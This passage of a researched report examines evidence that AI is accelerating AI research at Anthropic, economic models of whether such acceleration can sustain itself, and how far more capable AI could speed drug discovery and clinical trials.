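| Growth in AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Growth in AECI under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
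| Growth when the analysis includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |

The overall judgment has a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 and applies only to well-specified tasks. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgment. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) estimates from METR's graph that AECI now rises by about 29 points a year. If it has accelerated by a factor of 1.9, it used to rise by about 15 points a year.

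The figure of 1.4 is a serious complication. METR offers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The tests are also becoming too easy for the newest models, which makes further gains hard to see. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities of public models are also getting harder to measure. Because the benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, a doubled pace on them might mean a smaller gain, or possibly a larger one, on the messier work of a real company.

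Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its earlier pace. Even informed forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up, and Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

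METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, so most of the gain presumably comes from researchers working with AI.

The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of the total pace. If Anthropic's pace went from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is close to the 1.8 that Kwa's method gives for the spring, though both numbers are too rough for their agreement to be strong evidence.

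Readers cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. The redactions also cover estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

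AI does not explain all of the earlier jumps. Anthropic interviewed the people who worked on Mythos Preview and credited the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from the AI models available at the time. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about that model, quotes the company's explanation. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% figure applies to the pace a year later, when researchers had much stronger models.

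Soon after METR's report appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a comment thread begun in 2024), which was that Anthropic's progress may have sped up because the company adopted a training method OpenAI was already using. In mid-to-late 2024, OpenAI's models caused the best scores on Epoch AI's index to start rising about twice as fast. This is usually attributed to OpenAI's use of large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents, which were still too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled.

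If so, Anthropic caught up by using a method OpenAI already had, and the doubling is poor evidence of how much AI can speed up research. OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents, yet nostalgebraist sees only one speed-up at each company. If agents were enough to double the pace of progress, one might expect OpenAI's progress to have sped up a second time.

However, OpenAI's agents did not run for more hours than its researchers worked until June 2026, and the models they helped build may not have appeared yet. METR also saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not. The two explanations could both be partly true. A one-time change in training method should leave Anthropic's pace at its new level, while help from ever better AI should raise it further. One year of data is too little to tell the two apart.

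Dprkay found that METR's graph also fits well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace. METR had ruled out a jump with no change of pace, but Dprkay's version still includes an acceleration, though a smaller one. This reading is reasonable because a bigger model usually brings a gain that the next model of the same size does not repeat.

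Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that some of the recent progress came from research becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. AI's help probably explains a large part of Anthropic's current pace, but the public evidence that it explains as much as 80% is weak.

### Cotra's argument for a tenfold researcher uplift

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubled pace implies a far larger researcher uplift. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

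Cotra's estimate starts from the fact that models improve through both better methods and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For overall progress to double to four units while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so algorithmic progress must triple. If methods used to contribute two units for every one from compute, they must now contribute five units out of six, or 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra therefore puts the factor at 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

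The next step accounts for the experiments researchers need to find better methods. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, and uses the same kind of formula as Kwa. Doubling research output then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need a growing uplift just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months they would need perhaps a tenfold uplift, though she stresses that it could be substantially more or less. She compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days while one day passes outside. This is much more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people have to coordinate and cannot do ten days' thinking in one day.

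Each step of the argument goes in the right direction. If compute did not speed up, progress in methods must have sped up more than overall progress, and researchers must have sped up more than methods. This also explains why Cotra's figure is so much higher than the uplift of 3.5 at which Kwa expects research to double in speed. Kwa's calculation doubles only the speed of research, while Cotra's doubles the rate at which finished models improve and allows for ideas getting harder to find.

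The size of the uplift is uncertain because each step of the calculation magnifies any error in the one before. If methods and compute each used to contribute 1 unit of progress a year, and the total pace has doubled while compute's contribution has stayed the same, methods now contribute 3 units. Using METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, methods would contribute 1.4 units without AI. AI has then made algorithmic progress about 2.1 times as fast, which requires an uplift of about 4.6. If the pace has instead risen 1.4 times, as METR found when it included all developers, the same calculation gives an uplift of only 2.4. Neither figure accounts for easy ideas running out, which would raise both.

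Cotra finds support in informal reports from Anthropic staff, who estimate their uplift from internal models at about 12. But people in METR's first trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect, and the median answer in Anthropic's March poll was 4. Kwa's central estimate for the spring was 2.5. A rise from 2.5 to 10 within half a year is possible, since the models improved a lot in that time, but it would be remarkable.

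The argument also infers the cause of the acceleration from the acceleration itself. If a new training method produced more of it than METR thinks, the estimate of how much faster researchers have become is too high. The public figures are compatible with an uplift from about 2.5 to 10, and even the lower end would be a large change in how much a researcher can do. Whether such an uplift would keep growing by itself depends on how quickly good ideas and spare compute run out.

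### Anthropic's threshold and the dispute over it

Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds at which the company must treat its models as more dangerous. Since July 2026, one of these thresholds has concerned dramatic acceleration of AI progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's work on AI R&D is a plausible cause. METR had earlier objected, in its review of the company's February risk report, that the report's argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do all of the research.

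The threshold applies only to AI's contribution and excludes growth in compute, so a laboratory's total pace of research may have risen by more when it reaches the threshold. Kwa gives an example using an earlier version of the test. If a laboratory's compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, its research would be going about five times as fast by the time it reached the threshold.

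Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, placed the company just below the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate of slightly under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called an overall speedup above 2 "plausible".

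METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair, because nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2%, so an estimate of 1.97 gives no reason to think the true figure was below two rather than above it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra wrote that, on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company had crossed it. The policy's baseline leaves some room for disagreement, because METR compared the current pace with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's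 fastest sustained progress before AI helped much was quicker than the pace over that period, the current pace would amount to less than a doubling.

Anthropic changed its position within days. In early November, it said in its prospectus for investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. On November 9, it wrote that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it filed an amendment saying that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

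*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the two statements don't contradict each other, because the first judged only Mythos 5.2, while the second took in the progress Anthropic expects from its research as a whole. The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could make the determination without settling whether its pace had already doubled. The filing therefore adds a forecast by people who have seen the redacted evidence, but no new measurement that outsiders could compare with METR's.

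## Whether faster AI progress can feed itself

AI research will keep accelerating only if AI gets better at research faster than good ideas get harder to find. Published estimates put these two rates close together, with margins of error too wide to show which is higher. Most also leave out the chips that researchers need for experiments, and a shortage of chips could end the acceleration even if ideas remain plentiful.

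### A faster pace or a rising one

An agent that never improves speeds up a laboratory's progress only for a while, because the researchers run out of easy ideas sooner. If each new model makes a better agent, progress can keep accelerating. The doubling that METR measured at Anthropic is consistent with both possibilities, and the small-scale test of AIDE² was inconclusive.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that speeds up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Anthropic has been adding staff and chips while its progress has sped up, so the speedup alone does not show that its progress would keep accelerating without those additions.

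### Why ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues studied the opposing force, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. One of their examples is the semiconductor industry. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as steady progress that has required ever more research effort. With a fixed number of researchers, progress in chips would have slowed.

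AI research has the same problem, because each idea can be found only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions two large gains that developers have already made by removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. The next gain of the same size will probably take more work.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, illustrates the two opposing forces in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with an imaginary laboratory that has a fixed number of chips. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers AI is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four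 researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up.

Ideas get harder to find whether or not progress speeds up. Each doubling doubles the workforce, so progress speeds up if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

### The simplest model

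Economists express this with a number, r, which is how many times software capability doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Capability here means how much research the AI can do on a given set of chips, so a smarter model counts as a doubling if it raises output as much as running twice as many copies would.

By this definition, doubling capability takes 2^(1/r) times the total effort so far, and so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. If AI does all the research, the effort it supplies each month is proportional to its capability, which is twice as high for each new doubling. Dividing the work by the workforce gives:

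time for a doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

If r is 1.25, each doubling needs about 1.74 times as much work as the last and takes about 0.87 times as long. If r is 0.75, each doubling needs 2.52 times as much work and takes 1.26 times as long. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes six.

| Doubling | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
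|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 7.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Third | 9.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Fourth | 12.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Fifth | 15.1 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 50 | 30 | 23 |

Taken literally, the last column leads to infinite capability in just under four years, which is impossible. Forethought expects r to fall as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. In Forethought's follow-up analysis, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the result depends on that distance, on r, and on the size of the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research.

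In the short run, the initial speed-up can matter more than r, so a feedback loop that is certain to slow down eventually could still produce a year of very fast progress. Forethought works through a case in which the first doubling takes one month and r is only 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold within a year.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from years when people did nearly all the work. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, usually measured by the number of researchers. Tadepalli, for example, estimates that the efficiency of running language models doubles about 1.33 times a year and the research staff of leading laboratories doubles about 1.24 times a year, which gives a ratio of 1.07.

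Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates, including one for chess programs by Erdil and colleagues (2024) and two from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Software | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Language models (cost of running them) | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
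| Image recognition | Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Image recognition | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most central estimates are above 1, which favours acceleration, but only one range lies entirely above 1. The estimates are also not fully independent. According to the online version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, both Forethought analyses draw heavily on the same set of estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues.

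A larger problem is that nobody has a reliable figure for how fast efficiency grows. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues review include 1.5-fold a year for small models, threefold a year, and tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. If research effort triples each year, these estimates give r values of about 0.4, 1 and 2.1, so the choice of estimate can determine whether the model predicts a fizzle or an explosion.

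Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate needs experiments more than further analysis of old data. A laboratory could randomly give some teams more staff and others more chips, then compare what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the extra staff, which would be cheaper, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the people or twice the chips.

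### Many copies of a mediocre researcher

The model with a single r treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, but if an AI cannot do a task, running more copies of it does not help. Tadepalli objects that under this model, enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work a chip can do on tasks AI has already mastered, from the share of research tasks AI can do. If only efficiency improves, Amdahl's law applies, and the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only the share of tasks grows, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and its AI workforce does not grow. Lasting acceleration requires both to improve fast enough.

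The share of AI research tasks that are automated seems to be growing fast enough for progress to accelerate. Tadepalli infers this growth from METR's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a person before a model's success rate falls to 50%. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If long tasks are as rare in AI research as in METR's test, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Acceleration requires a score above 1, and this growth scores 3.45, while efficiency scores 1.07.

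Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. An explosion occurred in 49% of them, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. In 80% of the simulations efficiency was the tighter constraint, so the outcome depends heavily on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run. The model leaves out two important factors. AI might develop better research taste than any person, which would make an explosion more likely, and experiments need chips, which would make one less likely.

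### A check against recent models

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much more research a laboratory gets done for each point its models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In past data, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 raised a model's score by about 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. They also take r to be about 1. For the loop to keep going, a 6.5-point gain must then also multiply research effort by 2.7, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

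Recent gains seem to fall short of this. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. If the fourfold uplift Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 is correct, each point added about 9%, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is getting stronger but is not yet self-sustaining, and they do not rule out that it soon will be.

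A gain of 15% per point over the same stretch would have required an uplift of more than nine. Cotra estimated an uplift of about ten for October 2026, but the models had gained more points by then, so the gain per point may still have been below 15%. Staff uplift also overstates the growth in research effort, because experiments need chips as well as staff.

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. AI may speed up only some kinds of improvement, and some of these have low limits. If a kernel already uses half of what the hardware can deliver, for instance, its speed can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls on work that AI cannot yet do.

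### Can thinking replace experiments?

The main objection to a software-driven explosion in AI progress is that AI can increase a laboratory's research labor much faster than anyone can increase its supply of chips. How much this matters depends on whether labor can substitute for chips or complements them, in which case extra labor is of little use without more chips.

Suppose a thousand agents have ideas for improving the household-budget model, but the team has enough chips for only ten training runs. The agents' reasoning can replace hundreds of experiments if they can work out in advance which ten ideas are best, but most of their work is wasted if the only way to judge an idea is to test it.

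Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how much OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on compute and researchers between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. When the price of one input falls, firms tend to spend a larger share of their budget on it if it can replace the other, and a smaller share if it cannot. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, so compute and researchers looked like good substitutes.

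They then repeated the calculation, measuring compute instead as the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than pay, even though computing got cheaper. The elasticity was now about zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The data are too poor to settle which version is right. They contain only 27 observations, one per firm per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, although the second calculation is supposed to measure the effect of that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took up about 90%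 of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only about 10%.

If thinking and experiments are complements, a software explosion is possible only if even a fixed team of people would make ever faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. An intermediate case is also unfavorable to an explosion. If thinking and compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, doubling the AI workforce on the same chips multiplies research effort by only about 1.41. With an r of 1.25, each doubling then takes 1.23 times as long as the last (1.74 / 1.41), so progress slows. It would accelerate only if r were above 2, which is higher than any central estimate in the table.

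### Replies to the compute objection

Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new method trains the same model with half the compute, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the chips it has. To the worry that every new model takes months to train, Forethought similarly replies that more efficient methods could shorten the training.

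This works if researchers can keep learning from models of the same capability. But laboratories usually use such savings to build a more capable model, and if experiments must be nearly as large as the newest model to be informative, the laboratories can run no more of them than before.

Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict what will happen in large models. If a laboratory can rely on tests a thousandth of the full size, it can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size test. This could keep progress accelerating only if the ratio of full size to test size kept rising, so that each generation of AI learned more from the same chips. Guessing which small results will hold up is part of research taste, so the compute objection is weaker if AI can acquire that taste.

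Anthropic's experience so far gives the objection little support, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the doubled pace. But the company's compute was still growing, so its experience does not show what would happen if that growth stopped.

### Chips and electricity

A software explosion would by definition need no new chips. But the less thinking can replace experiments, the more the loop depends on a growing supply of chips. In the figures Tadepalli uses, better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon and more compute for the rest. If the supply of compute stopped growing, AI progress would slow by about half unless automated research made up the difference.

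The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to data that Cunningham and colleagues cite, but they see several ways this growth could slow. Electricity could run short, or the economy might not grow fast enough to pay for ever larger investments. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

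Some algorithmic progress also depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that better training methods had raised efficiency 2.5-fold a year in frontier-sized models, compared with 1.5-fold in small ones. Automated researchers limited to a fixed scale might therefore find less to improve than the historical record suggests.

Agents also need chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The company cannot use those chips for experiments at the same time.

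Better AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on more chips. This larger feedback loop through the economy might keep progress accelerating even if software alone could not. It would be slower than the software loop because factories and power stations take time to build.

### What forecasters and researchers expect

METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked for the chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Both groups answered before any of the evidence from 2026. A doubled pace at one company is not the tripling they were asked about, but it makes 8% look low.

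In July 2025, the experts at Toner and colleagues' workshop agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but disagreed on how likely it was. They discussed an explosion, a fizzle, the limit set by Amdahl's law, and an "expanding pie", in which AI takes over more and more tasks but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work. In that last case, progress could be very fast while people remained central to it.

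More recent forecasts by people who follow the laboratories closely are bolder. In May 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated the trend in the share of research that Claude leads and got near-full automation by the end of 2027. Cotra writes that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

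These forecasts don't settle whether the loop can sustain itself. Clark and Todd predict automation, but even if each AI builds its successor without help, each generation could take longer to build than the last. Cotra's timeline is based on the assumption that the acceleration compounds, which is the point in dispute.

Lorica reports that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. This evidence is more direct than calculations from public data and deserves more weight, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The finding also assumes that the company keeps buying chips, and it covers only one year. Toner and colleagues point out that when nobody has seen a bottleneck, it is hard to know whether none exists or whether one exists but has not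 started to matter.

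## What much more capable AI could do against disease

Much more capable AI would probably find promising treatments far faster than people can. Patients would also get new treatments sooner, but the speedup would be smaller, because finding a drug often takes less time than proving that it works. How much AI could do against disease therefore depends mostly on whether it can also make clinical trials shorter or more likely to succeed. AI has already sped up the search for drugs, but no drug discovered by AI has yet won approval in the United States.

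### Amodei's forecast

The most detailed optimistic case is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He considers what would happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for weeks, and can direct laboratory robots or human assistants. Its owner could run millions of copies, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei uses the same definition in his later essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, so the cures and the dangers he describes would come from the same systems.

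Amodei applies the economic idea of marginal return, the extra output from one more unit of something, to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and more intelligence likewise helps little with a task if something else is in short supply. He names five things that can limit the return to intelligence, and thinks intelligence could eventually provide ways around most of them.

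| Limit | Example | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Growing cells can take weeks, animal experiments months and human studies years | Laboratory methods that replace animal experiments |
| Lack of data | Few measurements separate one cause from thousands of others | Better measuring instruments |
| Complexity | It is hard to change one part of human metabolism predictably | Tools that act on one part precisely |
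| Human constraints | Legal requirements for trials, people's habits | A better trial system, or science that needs fewer trials |
| Physical laws | Every computation needs some minimum of energy | None |

The first four limits apply to biology, but Amodei still expects powerful AI to make it progress ten times as fast. His main reason is that, by his estimate, more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year. These discoveries are usually new ways to measure or change living things, such as CRISPR, a technique for editing genes.

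Amodei thinks that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate or more. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. Successful projects often started small, so money was not the main obstacle. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at once.

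Amodei concludes from this that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that it could make 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He lists advances that might follow, including preventing Alzheimer's disease, curing most mental illness and extending the human lifespan to 150 years. He calls all of this guesswork.

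Amodei writes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and that reductions of 95% or more now seem possible. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years. Even a full century of ordinary progress, compressed into a decade, would therefore fall slightly short of 95%.

The CRISPR example also supports the argument less than it seems to. Its importance is obvious in hindsight, but a researcher in 1990 would have had to pick it out from thousands of other oddities of bacteria. That takes research taste, and AI's is still uneven. CRISPR also shows a second kind of delay, since the first treatment based on it was approved in late 2023, about 11 years after researchers turned it into a gene-editing tool in 2012.

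Others think Amodei is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader objects that he seems to expect AI to stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for years, without explaining why progress would stop there. Amodei addresses this in a footnote. He thinks powerful AI will probably build still more powerful AI, but that this will add less than people imagine because the other limits remain, so his tenfold estimate doesn't rely on recursive self-improvement.

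In April 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that the end of disease was within reach, maybe within a decade or so. He also suggested that AI could cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. The claim about drug design is much easier to believe, because designing a drug is only one stage of ending a disease.

### From a target to an approved drug

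Most drugs act on a target, a molecule in the body (usually a protein) whose activity affects the disease. Researchers choose a target, design a compound that acts on it, and test the compound in cells and animals, then in people in three phases. The phase figures below come from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), which takes them from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Stage | Question | Where intelligence could help | What else takes time |
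|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | What drives the disease? | Connecting findings from different fields | Experiments, and poor data on causes |
| Designing a compound | What acts on the target and little else? | Proposing and ranking compounds | Making and testing them |
| Cell and animal tests | Is it safe enough to try in people? | Choosing tests that predict human results | Animals respond at their own pace |
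| Phase 1 (20 to 100 people, several months) | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Predicting side effects | Finding and observing volunteers |
| Phase 2 (up to several hundred patients, up to 2 years) | Does it seem to work? | Choosing suitable patients and measurements | Recruitment, and the pace of the disease |
| Phase 3 (300 to 3,000 patients, 1 to 4 years) | Is it better than the alternative? | Designing a more efficient trial | Recruitment, and effects that appear late |
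| Review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Preparing and checking the evidence | Legal procedure |

The whole process can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to figures that Bilodeau (2026) cites in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*. Intelligence comes closest to being the main limit in the first two stages. By phase 3, researchers know what they want to find out and mostly have to wait for the answer.

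Suppose a drug takes 12 years, five for discovery and seven for everything after it. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the five years shrink to half a year:

speed-up = 12 / (5/10 + 7) = 12 / 7.5 = 1.6

The drug arrives 4.5 years sooner, but the whole process is only 1.6 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, even instant discovery would make it at most 1.7 times as fast. Still, 4.5 years is a long time for a patient. People with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs, typically survive three to four years, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025) from PUMCH, a Beijing hospital that treats the disease.

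Amodei would dispute the seven years, because he thinks a drug that works very well could go through the whole process in about one year. If the later stages took a year and discovery took half a year, the total would be 1.5 years, an eighth of the current time.

This difference also determines how much researchers can learn from failure. Amodei accepts that they will need "a few tries" to get a treatment right. In ten years they could make six tries of 1.5 years each, but only one of 7.5 years. With a single try, they would have to be right the first time about nearly everything they can learn only from patients.

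### Why the success rate may matter more than speed

Most drugs that enter trials fail. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those pass phase 3. Out of 100 drugs, 70 reach phase 2, 23 reach phase 3 and about six pass phase 3. The next table compares the effects of different improvements, assuming that regulators approve every drug that passes phase 3.

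| Improvement | Years from start to approval | Successful drugs per 100 that enter trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 |
| Discovery becomes ten times faster | 7.5 | 6 |
| Phase 1 pass rate rises from 70% to 90% | 12 | 8 |
| Phase 2 pass rate doubles to 66% | 12 | 13 |

Faster discovery gets each successful drug to patients sooner, but 94 of every 100 candidates still fail. If the phase 2 success rate doubles, the same number of candidates produces twice as many new drugs. Funders would have to pay for twice as many phase 3 trials, but each would be as likely to succeed as before.

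Faster discovery could have a similar effect if companies used it to put more candidates into trials. Ten times as many candidates would give about 60 successful drugs instead of six, but testing them would take ten times as many trials, and correspondingly more patients, doctors and money. Speed therefore matters more than the success rate when good candidates are scarce, but less when there is too little capacity to run trials.

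Many drug-discovery scientists think the deeper problem is that cells and animals are poor models of sick people. A compound that cures a mouse may do nothing for a patient, so testing compounds on mice faster won't necessarily produce more drugs that work in people. Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley argued in 2016 that a small gain in how well such models predict human results can be worth more than screening ten or a hundred times as many compounds.

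More intelligence might help here by finding out why a model gives misleading results or by building a better one. Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and invents new methods, rather than just a tool for analysing existing data. Research systems in 2026 do some of that job.

### Hypotheses that survived laboratory tests

The best-known of these systems is Google's Co-Scientist, in which several agents built on Gemini propose hypotheses, criticise them and improve those that survive. Google DeepMind (2026) announced its publication in *Nature* in May. According to LabCritics' *Google DeepMind’s Co-Scientist Graduates from Research Demo to Nature Paper*, the system uses most of its compute to check ideas rather than produce them. It compares the ideas with published papers and databases of proteins and chemicals.

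*AI Co-Scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery* describes a test in which Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Google's researchers showed the 30 highest-ranked proposals to experts, who chose five for laboratory tests. Three of the five killed leukaemia cells.

Liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver, can lead to cirrhosis, which causes more than 1.4 million deaths a year, according to Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026). In the laboratory of the Stanford geneticist Gary Peltz, experts selected three of the 15 top proposals for treating fibrosis, and two of these significantly reduced scarring without harming other cells. One of the two drugs already had US approval for another illness, so doctors know a good deal about its safety, which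 could save years of early testing.

Three in five is a high success rate for new drug ideas, but specialists deserve part of the credit because they had already rejected 25 of the 30 leukaemia proposals. Killing cancer cells in a dish is also a fairly easy test, and many substances that pass it then fail in patients. According to Nature Asia, the researchers themselves caution that the leukaemia treatments still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

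In a third test, Co-Scientist proposed an explanation of how bacteria pass on resistance to antibiotics. Human researchers who had spent years on the question had already reached the same explanation and confirmed it by experiment. This is good evidence that the system can reach a correct idea in biology.

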